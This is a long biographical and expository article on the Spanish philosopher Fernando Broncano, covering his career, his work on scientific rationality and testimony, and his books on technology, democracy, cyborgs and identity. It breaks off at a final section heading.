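# Fernando Broncano: career and main works of a Spanish philosopher of science and technology

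## Who is Fernando Broncano, and what has his career been?

Fernando Broncano Rodríguez (born 1954) is a Spanish philosopher of science and technology and professor emeritus at the Universidad Carlos III de Madrid. He has written about what makes science rational, who should control technology in a democracy, how tools shape the people who use them, and how power spreads knowledge and ignorance. In 2025 he wrote about generative AI.

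Most of that work is in the philosophy of technology and epistemology. The philosophy of technology (in Spanish, *filosofía de la técnica*) studies what technical action and its products are, how they change, and who should control them. Epistemology, the theory of knowledge, studies what knowledge is, what justifies it, and how people share it. Broncano came to both fields from the philosophy of science, which was just becoming a profession in Spain when he was a student.

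### A late discipline

Spanish philosophers and scientists wrote about science throughout the twentieth century. But according to the philosopher Alfredo Marcos's *La filosofía de la ciencia en España durante el siglo XX* (2015), universities began to give the subject a lasting place only in the 1970s, as the country moved from dictatorship to democracy. An earlier attempt to establish the subject began in 1952, when the logician Miguel Sánchez-Mazas founded the journal *Theoria* and a learned society. The journal stopped in 1955, and Sánchez-Mazas went into exile a year later.

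Andrés Rivadulla (2025), in *Filosofía de la Ciencia en español a ambas orillas*, dates the discipline's beginning to 1950 and its consolidation to 1993. He also points out that a symposium on Karl Popper was held in the old society's name in Burgos in 1968, after its founder had left. The two chronologies conflict less than they seem to, because Marcos mostly counts jobs and courses, and a society can hold a symposium even when there are no jobs for philosophers of science.

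Those jobs came through the existing chairs of logic. When Spain sorted university teaching into official areas in the late 1980s, it grouped logic with the philosophy of science. Broncano's chair is therefore called "Logic and Philosophy of Science", although he has written little logic.

### Salamanca and Brown

Fernando Broncano was born in 1954 in Linares de Riofrío, in the province of Salamanca, according to an essay on two of his books by the Argentine writer Pablo Chacón. The essay is not a very careful source, since the same passage garbles the name of a Madrid university. Broncano studied at the University of Salamanca and received his doctorate in philosophy there in 1981. His supervisor was Miguel Ángel Quintanilla, as Pinto Freyre (2019) notes in *Agentes, prótesis e inter y ecodependencia*.

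Quintanilla, born in 1945, wrote his thesis on Popper. He later turned to the practical side of science and then to technology, which he treats as a set of complex systems. He also served in the Spanish Senate. Marcos names Broncano among the philosophers of science whom Quintanilla trained. Broncano followed Quintanilla's path fairly closely, moving from the rationality of science to the philosophy of technology.

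From his dissertation until 1990, Broncano worked on scientific rationality, and in particular on what his *Curriculum Vitae* of January 2020 calls "the problem of research programs". The term comes from Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian philosopher who taught in London. Popper had held that scientists should give up a theory when observation contradicts it, and historians of science objected that good scientists often keep such theories. Lakatos responded by judging research programmes rather than single theories. A research programme is a series of theories that share a hard core of assumptions. When a prediction fails, scientists keep the core and adjust the auxiliary hypotheses around it. In the nineteenth century, for example, Uranus departed from the orbit that Newton's laws predicted. Astronomers kept the laws, proposed an unseen planet, and found Neptune. Lakatos called a programme progressive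 as long as its adjustments predict new facts in this way. If they only explain away failures after the event, the programme is degenerating and scientists have a reason to leave it.

A degenerating programme may recover, so no one can use the criterion to determine when to abandon it. Paul Feyerabend, who denied that any fixed method governs science, pressed this objection hard. The dispute was still fresh in Spain when Broncano was writing his thesis, because the volume in which Lakatos, Popper, Feyerabend and others debated it had appeared in Spanish only in 1975. He was still engaged with it to some extent in 1999, when he wrote an introduction, "Uno de los nuestros" ("One of Us"), for a book by Feyerabend, according to Dieguez Lucena's bibliography in *Filosofía de la Ciencia*.

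After his doctorate, Broncano continued his studies under Ernest Sosa at Brown University in the United States, according to Universidad Carlos III de Madrid's short biography *Fernando Broncano*, which does not date the stay. Sosa is one of the founders of virtue epistemology. He holds that a belief is knowledge when it is true because of the believer's competence, much as a shot shows an archer's skill only if it hits because of that skill and not because of a lucky gust. Sosa's ideas took a while to appear in Broncano's publications. By 2009 Broncano was discussing Sosa's system in the journal *Teorema*, and in his CV he describes his more recent theoretical work as a study of agency in the theory of virtues.

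### From theories to the people who hold them

In his early articles, Broncano defends scientific realism, roughly the view that science describes a world that exists independently of it. These articles are more technical than the books he later became known for. The bibliographic site PhilPeople has summaries of several of them.

"La observación y el realismo" (1985) takes up the fact that what scientists observe depends partly on the theories they already hold, which is a problem for anyone who thinks observation settles scientific disputes. Broncano treats observation as gathering information from the environment, and says that how well it works depends on the theories underneath it. Theory then works rather like the lens in a telescope, since a bad lens distorts but the remedy is a better lens rather than none. This may not answer the sceptic, because one still needs a way to tell better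 theories from worse ones without relying on observations made with their help.

In "Verdad y explicación" (1992), Broncano criticized minimalism about truth, the view that calling a sentence true adds nothing to asserting it. He objected that people use truth to explain things. For instance, someone might say that an expedition reached the coast because its guide's belief about the river was true. Broncano argued that theories that eliminate truth cannot account for this use, and that a concept has explanatory power only if it represents a natural property. A minimalist can reply that the expedition reached the coast because the river runs west and the guide believed that it did, and that the word "true" merely saves spelling this out. Broncano returned to the topic two years later in a paper on truth and its "substitutes" in scientific explanation.

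Meanwhile, his interest had moved from the rationality of science to that of individuals, and to the findings of experimental psychology about it. Psychologists, above all Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, had shown that people often judge how likely something is by how closely it resembles a typical case, which leads to systematic mistakes. Some readers concluded that people are not rational. In a chapter published in English in 1996, Broncano discussed this scepticism and judgements based on prototypes, and he returned to the same experiments in a 2013 book on identity. Also in 1996, by his own dating, he coordinated the volume on the philosophy of mind in the *Enciclopedia Iberoamericana de Filosofía*, a large collective reference work.

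By then he was also working on technology, the subject of books he published in 2000 and 2006. Marcos counts him among the people who turned Spanish philosophy of science towards practical questions, a change which Marcos thinks left the field less clearly defined. Marcos also relies on Broncano's 2009 survey for the history of the field. In it, Broncano identified the debates that shaped the discipline in Spain, including those on the rationality of science, theory change and realism, in which he had begun his own career.

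### The chair and the offices

Broncano became *catedrático*, the highest rank of permanent professor in a Spanish public university, at Carlos III in 2004. His CVs date neither the posts he held at Salamanca nor his move to Madrid. They do date the offices he has held in journals, societies and his own university:

| Years | Office |
|---|---|
| 1986–1990 | Secretary of the journal *Theoria* |
| 1994–2000 | Secretary of the Sociedad de Lógica, Metodología y Filosofía de la Ciencia en España, the Spanish society for logic and philosophy of science |
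| 2004–2009 | Associate editor of *Theoria*, for science, technology and society |
| 2004–2013 | Vice-president of the Sociedad Española de Filosofía Analítica, the Spanish society for analytic philosophy |
| 2011–2016 | Director of the master's degree in theory and criticism of culture, Carlos III |
| 2012–2016 | Director of the doctoral programme in humanities, Carlos III |

The first two entries show that he was involved with both institutions close to their founding. Sánchez-Mazas revived *Theoria* in 1985, after nearly thirty years in exile, and Broncano became its secretary a year later. The society grew out of a committee that a group of philosophers elected in 1992. Accounts of Broncano's role in it differ slightly. Marcos lists Eulalia Pérez Sedeño as the committee's secretary and treasurer and Broncano as an ordinary member, and says that the committee became the society's first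 board. Broncano lists himself as secretary from 1994. It seems most likely that the board reassigned its offices after the founding congress of December 1993, in which case both accounts can be right.

At Carlos III he worked in the humanities department, and his teaching went well beyond the philosophy of science. He joined a research group on the relations between literature, philosophy and science, and taught on a master's degree in theatrical creation under the playwright Juan Mayorga. He also taught on doctoral programmes at the University of the Basque Country and the Autonomous University of Madrid. *Retrat de Fernando Broncano*, an author profile on barcelona.cat, calls his opposition to the split between scientific and humanistic culture "militant", and the range of his teaching supports that description.

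### Collaborators

Broncano, Quintanilla and J. R. Álvarez edited the proceedings of a congress, published in Salamanca in 1986. One volume covers the philosophy and history of science, and the other covers logic and the philosophy of language.

His longest philosophical partnership is probably with Jesús Vega Encabo, who earned his doctorate at Salamanca in 1997 and now holds a chair at the Autonomous University of Madrid. In 2007 they organised an international symposium on testimony, meaning knowledge that people get from being told things, and *Theoria* published the results as a special issue in 2008. Many philosophers think a hearer is entitled to believe a speaker because the hearer has evidence that this speaker, or speakers in general, are reliable. In his article for the issue, Broncano based the entitlement on the relation between the two people instead. He argued that they form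 a mutual intention to share knowledge, which begins with each modelling what the other is in a position to know. On this view, accepting testimony is a joint act that gives both of them duties, and its success is a social achievement.

This explains well why a person feels wronged, and not just misinformed, when a friend turns out to have lied. Whether it also explains knowledge is less clear, because two people can both have the best intentions and still be wrong. The account therefore seems to need some appeal to reliability after all, perhaps through the idea of a "genuine achievement".

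Broncano and Vega Encabo developed this theme further in "Engaged Epistemic Agents" (2011), where they treat knowledge as an achievement and ask what a knower must contribute for the success to count as their own. Sosa's influence on the paper is clear. Vega Encabo's *Currículum abreviado (CVA)* also lists a joint article from 2015 on normativity and rationality.

He and Antonio Gaitán led two publicly funded research projects. The first (2016–2017) studied how social interaction forms the subject, through identity, norms and the meaning of action. The second, "Political epistemology: pathologies of knowledge", ran from 2019 to 2022, and his book on that topic came out in 2020. He returned to trust in a 2017 article with Simone Belli in the journal *Metaphilosophy*. They argue that trust is a meta-emotion that comes before first-order emotions, and they use narratives to show it at work.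 The research portal of the University of the Basque Country (EHU) lists a 2021 chapter he co-wrote on citizen science and how to govern scientific knowledge as a commons.

### Present role

Broncano is now professor emeritus of logic and philosophy of science, according to *Fernando Broncano*, his profile page at Science Media Centre España, an office that collects expert reactions to science news for journalists. The page gives no year of retirement, and both of his CVs still list him as a serving professor. The centre has asked him about the death of the physicist Peter Higgs, in 2024, and about an editorial in *Science Advances* on how people get used to the repeated violation of democratic norms. The second topic is closer to his last funded project, which was on the politics of knowledge.

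### Numbers and namesakes

Some of the figures in Broncano's CVs are inconsistent. In the one dated 15 January 2020, he reports 511 citations on Google Scholar and, a few lines earlier, "over one thousand". In a later, undated *Curriculum Vitae* in Spanish, he reports 1,756. This probably doesn't reflect a sudden rise in citations, because the 511 appears to be a figure from about 2014 that he never updated. Beside it he gives an average of 46.4 citations a year, based on 232 citations since 2009, which works out at exactly five years. The number of doctoral theses he has supervised is less clear, because both CVs give sixteen in the summary and twenty in the lists. Both give twelve books and more than a hundred articles and chapters.

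Catalogues confuse Broncano with Fernando Broncano-Berrocal, an epistemologist at the University of Barcelona who took his doctorate at Girona in 2013 and whose own list of publications starts that year. Philosophie.ch's page *Fernando Broncano-Berrocal* lists under his name the article on trust with Belli, "Engaged Epistemic Agents" and the 1996 chapter on prototypes, which appeared seventeen years before his doctorate. The first of these is in Broncano Rodríguez's own CV, and Vega Encabo gives his co-author on the second as "Broncano Rodríguez". PhilPeople's page for Broncano Rodríguez, in turn, includes a 2019 paper on lotteries and statistical evidence by Broncano-Berrocal.

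Publication dates are enough to tell which man wrote most of the early papers, but not those from 2013 onwards, when both were writing about virtue epistemology, sometimes as just "Fernando Broncano". Vega Encabo has also worked with both men. For these later papers, the safest check is the author's university, given on the first page.

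## What do his books on technology and democracy argue?

Broncano's three books on technology came out between 1995 and 2006. He edited the first, *Nuevas meditaciones sobre la técnica* ("New Meditations on Technique", 1995), a collection of essays by several authors, though the short biography from Universidad Carlos III de Madrid lists it among his books with no note that he was the editor. He wrote the other two himself. In *Mundos artificiales* ("Artificial Worlds", 2000) he explains how techniques change, and in *Entre ingenieros y ciudadanos* ("Between Engineers and Citizens", 2006) he asks how a democracy can control them.

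### An answer to Ortega

The 1995 title almost certainly alludes to José Ortega y Gasset, the best-known Spanish philosopher of the twentieth century. According to *Un breve esbozo de la filosofía de la tecnología* (Alonso and D'Antonio, 2021), Ortega was the first to join the words *meditación* and *técnica* in Spanish, in a 1933 summer course that became the book *Meditación de la técnica*. Ortega held that human beings do not fit into nature as other animals do, so they have to build a second, artificial nature on top of it. In his view, what they build depends on a project of life that exists before any technique and determines what they want, so technique supplies the means but never the ends.

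The philosopher Diego Lawler counts Broncano among the members of a "Salamanca School" that formed around Quintanilla in the 1980s. According to Lawler's *La escuela salmantina de filosofía de la tecnología*, the school kept Ortega's idea that humans are technical beings but rejected the idea that the ends they pursue come from outside technique.

The collection has several authors and no single thesis, but Broncano gives his own view on this point in a later article, *Diseños técnicos y capacidades prácticas* (2007). He argues that people cannot conceive of their most important ends until they have some idea of the means. Before wage labour, for example, nobody could have thought of overcoming the division between work and leisure. The contraceptive pill likewise created possibilities for which societies had to find new values.

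A defender of Ortega could reply that people wanted to avoid pregnancy, or to fly, long before they had a good way to do either. Broncano's claim is more convincing as an account of the values that govern a new ability than of the desire for it.

### How techniques change

In *Mundos artificiales*, Broncano argues against technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own logic and society can only adapt. The 2007 article reuses parts of the book's third chapter, so it gives a fair idea of the argument. Broncano objects that determinism makes every democratic demand about technology futile. He accuses the American political theorist Langdon Winner of inconsistency for calling technology autonomous while also calling for its democratization. This objection shows at most that a democrat should not be a determinist. To show that determinism is false, Broncano needs an account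 of technical change that leaves room for choice.

Broncano begins with tools, which chimpanzees also make, but humans seem to be the only surviving species that makes tools for making other tools. Techniques can then combine, so a limited stock of parts yields an unlimited variety of artefacts. Broncano places each artefact in a "landscape of efficacy", where the height of a point represents how well a design works. A good design sits on a local peak, so small changes make it worse, but there may be higher peaks elsewhere. Every innovation opens a fork in the paths across this landscape. Materials, forms and functions also change at different speeds. Broncano cites an estimate that the first cars contained fewer than a hundred materials and that recent ones may contain more than four thousand.

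He thinks inventive talent is about equally common in every age, so it cannot explain why change sped up. He gives much of the credit to technical drawing, which took its modern form between about 1650 and 1800, above all in shipbuilding. When the French navy standardized its warships, master builders had to make their methods public and began to work from shared plans. The English navy used plans to try out variations without building a ship each time. Drawings recorded what earlier designers knew, so later designers could build on it.

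He also rejects profit as the explanation. In a note to *La agencia técnica* (2005), he recalls the argument of *Mundos artificiales* that a major new technique changes the options among which people calculate their profits. He adds that many of the main modern techniques came from military programmes that made little economic sense.

The last part of the account is about use. Engineers in ancient Alexandria built devices driven by steam, but people treated them as ornaments. Drawing on work by Jesús Vega, Broncano argues that society's expectations of what such devices were for held steam power back, rather than any lack of knowledge or skill among the engineers. He allows for other factors, which probably mattered more than he suggests. James Watt's engine needed accurately bored cylinders, which English ironworkers could make only from the 1770s. If the Alexandrians could not have built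 a useful engine, they did not miss an opportunity.

Broncano Rodríguez states in his CV that *Mundos artificiales* has notably influenced Spanish philosophy of technology. Other writers lend this some support, though much of it comes from people close to him. Lawler, who counts himself in the Salamanca School, cites the book for the idea that technological practices are systems of intentional actions. Vega, Broncano's long-standing collaborator, and Lawler (2005) cite it, together with the social theorist Jon Elster, on the use of artefacts to make other artefacts. Alonso and D'Antonio are more independent. They credit Quintanilla and Broncano with developing a philosophy of technology in Spain when most of their colleagues wrote case studies of particular technologies, but they do not single out this book. The publisher's description of a 2018 survey volume, Laspra's *Spanish Philosophy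 of Technology*, names Quintanilla and Javier Echeverría, but not Broncano, as the field's main references. The book clearly mattered within the Salamanca group, but its wider influence is harder to establish.

### Engineers and citizens

The 2006 book starts from a myth in Plato's *Protagoras*. Epimetheus gives the animals fur, claws and speed and has nothing left for humans. His brother Prometheus steals fire and technical skill for them, but they still wrong one another and cannot live together. Zeus sends Hermes to bring them justice and a sense of shame. Hermes asks whether to give these to everyone or only to a few, as with medicine, where one doctor serves many patients. Zeus chooses everyone, since otherwise there could be no cities. For this reason, Protagoras says, the Athenians listen only to shipbuilders about ships but let anyone speak about justice.

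However, many decisions raise technical questions and questions of justice at once. Suppose a city has to choose between a tram line and a larger bus fleet (the example is not Broncano's). If the engineers' passenger forecast counts journeys to work but leaves out short trips to a clinic or a school, it will favour a fast line into the centre. The engineers have then partly decided whose journeys matter, perhaps without noticing, and citizens who discuss only whether the finished plan is fair are too late to influence that decision.

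Broncano argues against dividing control of technology into a technical part for experts and a reflective part for everyone else. Marín-Casanova (2007), in his review *Entre ingenieros y ciudadanos*, identifies this as the core of the book. The argument rests on the premise that humans are cyborgs, with no gap between the natural and the artificial in them. If technique is part of what citizens are, they cannot discuss their common life first and their tools afterwards. Rebolledo (2013), in a review also titled *Entre ingenieros y ciudadanos*, cites the political form of the claim. Some democracies are impossible in some technical conditions, as a state under written law needs writing, and some techniques are impossible in some democracies.

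#### What a city could do

The second chapter concerns pragmatic possibilities, the things people could bring about with the skills and means they have. In *Diseños técnicos y capacidades prácticas*, Broncano reaches these by starting with what the laws of nature allow. He narrows this to what people can imagine and want, then to what remains legitimate after public discussion of values, and finally to what people have a workable plan and the ability to carry out. A design is a conjecture that something belongs to this last group, and only building it can show whether the conjecture is right.

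A tram up a steep hill is not yet a pragmatic possibility if nobody in the city can maintain it and the city can neither hire nor train people who could, even if it breaks no law of physics and the whole city supports it. It becomes one once the city can train mechanics. The idea bears on politics because a population with few technical abilities has fewer futures to choose from, however freely it votes. Marín-Casanova reports that Broncano concludes a just and free society is unimaginable unless its citizens develop their technological capabilities.

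New possibilities also bring risk. Broncano therefore treats technological rationality as a balance between novelty and control, and thinks that fear can be as irrational as daring. The book's third chapter is about novelty and the fourth is about control.

#### Design

For Broncano, technology involves design, which distinguishes it from the mere technique that artisans use to change the world, often with great skill. According to Marín-Casanova's summary, this requires the makers to represent the product before it exists, control that representation by scientific means, and do so under public responsibility.

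Broncano regards design as a political activity because a plan, such as one for a tram line, determines what the city will be like. Planners can move a tram stop on a map and calculate the effect before anyone digs up a street, and a councillor who approves a bad route can lose office. In many cities, by contrast, private minibuses go wherever there are passengers. They may serve people well, but nobody planned or tested the network, and nobody is accountable for it.

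The third condition is the doubtful one, because engineers on a secret weapons programme use models and science and surely produce technology, yet answer to almost nobody in public. The condition makes better sense as a standard that technology ought to meet. Broncano treats it this way in the 2007 article, where he calls public participation a "normative condition" and writes that without it technology is not yet a rational and collective way of transforming reality.

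Broncano wants users to take part in design early, because they know things that designers do not. He compares designing to dancing a tango, in which each partner has to adjust to the other. Users also keep changing artefacts after the engineers have finished. The Dutch sociologist Wiebe Bijker had shown how different groups of riders influenced the design of the early bicycle in different ways, and concluded that two social interpretations make two different objects. Broncano replies that an interpretation alone does not turn a steam engine into an iron horse. He accepts only that two ways of using an object can lead people to redesign it in two ways.

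#### Control

Critics of technology such as the American historian Lewis Mumford saw the wish for control as a wish to dominate. In *La agencia técnica*, which shares its subject and part of its title with the book's fourth chapter, Broncano replies that this criticism relies on an outdated picture in which a mind stands apart from a passive world and gives it orders. He points to the governor on Watt's steam engine, which has two balls that spin with the engine's shaft. When the shaft turns too fast, the balls swing outwards and reduce the steam, and when it slows they drop and let more in, so the speed stays roughly constant without anyone giving an order.

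He draws on such devices to define control as preserving a property that matters. A thermostat controls the temperature of a room, not the room itself. Similarly, the city can control how long people wait for a tram by holding back early trams and sending out a spare when one breaks down, though it does not control its traffic as a whole.

Somebody still has to choose the property. Two cities with identical trams would serve different districts if one kept the average speed high and the other kept the longest wait under ten minutes. The governor cannot determine which speed is right. Broncano has removed the commanding mind from the machinery, but who sets the target remains a political question.

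Part of his answer is to distinguish power from authority. Power over others rests on threat and discipline, while authority is control that people knowingly hand over for a limited purpose and can take back. In his example, a bus driver has authority over the passengers, who could hold an assembly and replace the driver if they lost confidence. On this model, experts should have the same kind of authority. But passengers can see when a driver is reckless, whereas few citizens can tell a bad traffic forecast from a good one, so they would need other experts to check it and some reason to trust those experts.

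#### Three ways of placing the expert

In the last chapter, Broncano examines three ways of repairing Epimetheus's mistake: social planning of science and technology, a communitarian approach, and a countercultural one. Roughly, planning in the city would mean that public authorities set the goals and direct the experts towards them. A communitarian would have the experts serve the values the community already shares. Someone from the counterculture would distrust the official transport system and look for alternatives outside it.

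According to Marín-Casanova, Broncano objects that all three treat technology as external to human life. They keep reasoning about means separate from reasoning about values, and as long as that division stands, the tension between expert and citizen is unbearable. The objection works well against planning, since the planners' goals depend on what engineers tell them is feasible. It seems less fair to the communitarian, who could agree that techniques shape a community's values and still want the community to decide.

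In *Diseños técnicos y capacidades prácticas*, Broncano defends the distinction between experts and everyone else, rejecting Feyerabend's proposal that all citizens should have an equal say over science. He argues that science survives only if it keeps its own quality controls, just as justice would not survive if the public voted on how to apply the law in each case. Juries work because everyone knows which decisions juries are supposed to make.

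Broncano proposes a kind of social contract for science and technology. A society would settle what it is to be an expert in the city and what well-ordered science and technology would look like before arguing about particular policies. He also wants permanent public institutions for discussing technological alternatives. These would help the city with its forecast, because citizens could ask which journeys to count before the engineers begin. They would help less if the hill district and the centre still wanted different things after a proper discussion. Broncano asks each side to respect the other's perspective, but he gives no rule for deciding between them.

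### Who answers for what nobody foresaw?

Marín-Casanova raises an objection on behalf of a "malicious" critic, who might accuse Broncano of blind optimism. The critic says that technical effects accumulate until nobody can trace the outcome back to the people who began it, and that they go far beyond what anyone could have predicted. If so, technology is less something people do than a cumulative result of its own procedures, and it is no longer clear what responsibility for it could mean.

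In *La agencia técnica*, Broncano accepts that unwanted consequences are the rule, and he bases the precautionary principle on this. But Marín-Casanova reads him as replying that nobody will make progress on control while they separate means from ends, and the controlling mind from the reality it controls. Control, understood as the preservation of properties, does not require that separation.

This answers more of the objection than it may seem to, because people can control things they did not foresee, contrary to what the critic assumes. A thermostat keeps a room warm whether the cold comes from the weather or an open window. Similarly, if the tram unexpectedly pushes up rents along its route, a city that monitors rents and can build housing or limit increases may still keep the area affordable.

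However, it has to be watching rents. People don't preserve a property they haven't thought of as mattering, and unforeseen harms often affect such properties. Correction also has to come in time, because tenants who have already left may not return. Broncano also sets a stricter standard when he describes control of an action as achieving what one seeks "and only what one seeks". If unwanted consequences are the rule, hardly any technical action meets this standard, so control must be a matter of degree.

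Knowing who could keep rents down now does not settle the harder question of who is responsible for families having already left. Broncano addresses this question in the 2007 article, where he argues that the agent of technology is a collective that includes users and the wider society as well as engineers. He holds people responsible even for the unintended consequences of actions they chose freely, and he recognizes that actions can each be rational while their combined result is not.

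This works reasonably well for the tram, since a council approved it and its successors can compensate the tenants. It works less well for the congestion that made the city want a tram, because thousands of people bought cars over several decades, each with good reasons, and no institution decided how many cars there should be. Broncano could say that the city should have had such an institution. That would be a good reason to create one, but it does not show who was responsible when none existed.

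## What do his books on cyborgs, identity and knowledge argue?

In his 2006 book, Broncano assumed that citizens are cyborgs. He argued for this in *La melancolía del ciborg* ("The Melancholy of the Cyborg", 2009). If artefacts are part of what people are, who someone is and what they can do depend on the artefacts they have. In later books he applied this idea to personal identity, and then to knowledge.

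### Why everyone is a cyborg

As Pinto Freyre points out, Broncano uses the word "cyborg" differently from the people who coined it. Manfred Clynes, an engineer, and Nathan Kline, a psychiatrist, introduced it in 1960 for astronauts whose bodies would be adapted to space by drugs and devices. They proposed improving a natural human being, whereas Broncano thinks no such being ever existed.

In *La melancolía del ciborg*, Broncano (2009) rejects the myth of Epimetheus, which had opened his 2006 book. A tradition that includes Ortega and the German philosopher Arnold Gehlen used the myth to build a theory that humans are unfinished animals who need technique to complete them. Broncano objects that this theory relies on bad biology. It assumes that every organ exists for its apparent purpose, so that tortoises have shells for protection and humans stand out as the animal without equipment. The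 palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould had long criticized this way of reading evolution, because a trait can spread for reasons that have little to do with its present use. Broncano concludes that humans are not unfinished, because their ancestors already lived among artefacts and that environment helped form the species.

Gould's criticism weakens the old theory but doesn't establish the new one, which needs evidence that artefacts affected human evolution. There is good evidence that the earliest ones did. Stone tools are more than two million years older than *Homo sapiens*, and ancestors who cut up and cooked their food could manage with smaller teeth. Broncano also lists writing, with clay and fire, among the things that make up a cyborg, but writing is only about five thousand years old. It could have changed how people live and think, but it is too recent to have made the species. His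 thesis therefore combines claims about evolution and upbringing, and most of his later work depends only on the claim about upbringing.

Broncano calls an artefact a prosthesis if it becomes part of the body, unlike a tool, which people use only occasionally. Every prosthesis is a nuisance at first. New shoes, for example, pinch until the wearer's habits adjust and she stops noticing them. Some prostheses, such as glasses and pacemakers, restore a lost function. Broncano is more interested in those that create new functions, and he includes clothes, houses, domestic animals, laws and rituals among them. He thinks cultural prostheses have changed humans most, first language, then writing, mathematics and music. His definition hardly covers this list, since a house does not become part of anyone's body as a shoe does. The list makes more sense if a prosthesis is anything whose loss would leave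 a person unable to act as before.

Broncano opens the book by acknowledging that Donna Haraway, María Lugones, Rosi Braidotti and Andy Clark, among others, have already told what he is about to tell. He takes mainly political ideas from Haraway, an American theorist of science and feminism. In her "Cyborg Manifesto" of 1985, the cyborg breaks down the divisions between human and animal and between organism and machine. Broncano likewise holds that such pairs of opposites contain the seed of domination and exclusion. He even avoids the word "human". In a passage that Pinto Freyre quotes, he explains that people who declared all men rational also made war on "barbarians" in the name of that abstraction.

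### What melancholy knows

Unlike Haraway's cyborg, Broncano's cyborgs are melancholy. Haraway writes that her cyborg would not recognize the Garden of Eden, so it has no paradise to miss. According to the description of *La Melancolía del ciborg* by its publisher, Herder, Broncano's cyborgs suffer from being uprooted and long for a natural world they cannot return to. This longing is odd, because on his own account humans have never lived without artefacts.

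The epilogue explains it better. Broncano describes modern melancholy there as a response to unrealized possibilities, and treats it as a form of knowledge rather than an illness or a disenchantment. For example, a woman who learns to read at fifty (the example is not his) can now read the newspaper, but she can also see for the first time what she might have done if someone had taught her at ten. Through her sadness she learns something true about her life, which she could not have learned without the prosthesis of reading. Chacón reports a related idea of Broncano's, that old buildings and photographs hide people's dreams of what they wanted to be, and that these dreams were part of what they were.

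However, people also regret things that were never possible, such as a singing career that a poor voice ruled out from the start. Melancholy is knowledge only if the lost possibility was pragmatic, meaning within people's reach, and people cannot tell from the feeling alone whether it was.

### Artefacts as carriers of agency

In *La estrategia del simbionte* ("The Strategy of the Symbiont", 2012), Broncano treats artefacts as the vehicles of agency. As Pinto Freyre explains the idea, people act through artefacts, which also give them new reasons to act and preserve the memories on which later decisions depend. His article *Humanismo ciborg* (Broncano, 2012) illustrates this with football. Without the ball there is no game, so the ball is not an instrument for playing it. Broncano compares theorists who ignore the material side of culture to a coach who teaches football with cards showing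 the word "ball".

Broncano adds that an artefact exists only in a network of other artefacts and institutions. Pinto Freyre gives the example of a person with paraplegia, who needs both a wheelchair and surroundings adapted to it. Suppose she wants to speak at a council meeting. She needs the chair to use the ramp at the town hall, but she can't get there if a high kerb blocks her way. She also needs a working lift and someone to repair it when it breaks. A councillor who walks to the meeting also depends on artefacts, including pavements, stairs and shoes, but he doesn't notice them because the city built them for bodies like his.

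A kerb that blocks a single journey plausibly takes away an opportunity but leaves her agency intact, since she still has reasons and still makes decisions. But if kerbs mean she can never get to a meeting, she may stop considering whether to stand for the council, and then they have affected her reasons too.

Artefacts carry agency in this sense without being agents on their own. The lift that takes someone to a meeting has no intentions. In *Humanismo ciborg*, Broncano follows Marx in criticizing fetishism, in which relations between things replace relations between people, as when people speak as if money or the market acted by itself. Pinto Freyre extends the idea of artefacts, saying that other people are also artefacts for each of us because they give us reasons and keep our memories. This fits badly with Broncano's account of testimony, in which speaker and hearer have duties to each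 other, since nobody has duties to an artefact such as a notebook.

If artefacts matter this much to what people can do, designing them is a task for the humanities as well. Broncano wants engineers to have a leading role in the humanities, as they did in the Renaissance, and to think of themselves as makers of new forms of agency. He returned to culture and its relation to power in *Cultura es nombre de derrota* ("Culture Is a Name for Defeat", 2018). *Espacios de intimidad y cultura material* ("Spaces of Intimacy and Material Culture"), from about the end of the decade, discusses artefacts in private life.

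### Identity as a story and a plan

*Sujetos en la niebla* ("Subjects in the Fog", 2013) is about personal identity, which Broncano considers a concept in crisis. He reviews the evidence against modern philosophers' view of a self that knows and governs itself. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, many ordinary people gave what they believed were dangerous electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. Leon Festinger found that people change their opinions to fit what they have already done. Broncano accepts that people control themselves less than they think, but he keeps the concept of identity. According to Pinto Freyre, he does so partly for political reasons, since movements such as feminism demand recognition for different ways of being a subject and so need some idea of what a subject is.

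Broncano's solution is to define identity through agency, in relation to both the past and the future. For the past, a person has an identity if she can connect her actions into a story in which her motives explain them, an idea Pinto Freyre traces to Bernard Williams and Paul Ricoeur. For the future, she can imagine a life and treat it as a reason to act now. If the wheelchair user imagines herself as a councillor, she has a reason to go to tonight's meeting. Pinto Freyre adds a caution from the Spanish philosopher Tomás Pollán that she should stay open to better reasons she finds along the way.

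The experiments are a problem for the backward-looking part, because people who misunderstand their own motives can tell a coherent story that is false. According to Chacón, Broncano answers that nobody can say who they are in the first person alone. They also need what others say to them and about them, or else their identity would be little more than a passport number. A friend might remind the wheelchair user that she left a job because of the stairs, not because it bored her, as she now says.

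This only helps if the other people are honest and willing to listen, and Broncano knows that they may not be. In the 2009 book he discusses Kafka's novels, in which a bureaucracy makes people guilty though they have done nothing wrong. An identity that depends on other people's voices is at risk when those people have power and do not listen.

### Who counts as a cyborg?

Pinto Freyre complains that Broncano does not make clear whom the word "cyborg" covers. It can apply to all humans or, in a narrower sense closer to Haraway's, to people who are denied full standing, such as women, colonized peoples and psychiatric patients. Pinto Freyre says that Broncano mixes the two senses, though he grants that a reader can tell them apart and that Broncano avoids serious confusion. Mixing them risks starting an argument from everyone's dependence on artefacts and drawing conclusions only about excluded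 people.

Broncano's remarks on prostheses suggest how the two senses of "cyborg" are connected. Everyone depends on artefacts, but people forget the ones that fit. A wheelchair user cannot forget hers, because she meets a kerb at every corner. In the narrow sense, then, cyborgs are the people who cannot overlook their dependence on artefacts.

This deals with the ambiguity fairly well, but it doesn't support Pinto Freyre's further hope that the excluded will invent the artefacts that free them. Knowing where the kerbs are helps a designer but does not teach anyone to design a lift. In *Sinopsis de Conocimiento expropiado*, Broncano (2022) himself sympathizes with the view that people who suffer discrimination understand its causes better, but sees no necessary connection between disadvantage and insight.

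Pinto Freyre also objects that Broncano takes no clear position on transhumanism, the movement to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. The ecological philosopher Jorge Riechmann rejects its optimistic forms and stresses that humans depend on one another and on ecosystems. Broncano does not expressly reject those forms, and in the epilogue he counts Riechmann himself as a "melancholy cyborg".

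Broncano's texts contain part of an answer. If humans are not unfinished, there is no reason to regard the body in general as a defect for technology to repair. In a note in the 2009 book, he also warns that many technological policies may belong to eugenics, which he says has always served to protect an imaginary identity against supposedly inferior races. In *Humanismo ciborg* he denies that history has a privileged direction that deserves to be called progress. But these points do not address the ecological worry. A world with excellent prostheses for everyone could still use more energy and materials than the planet can supply, and Broncano's idea of the cyborg sets no limit on that use.

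### How people lose knowledge

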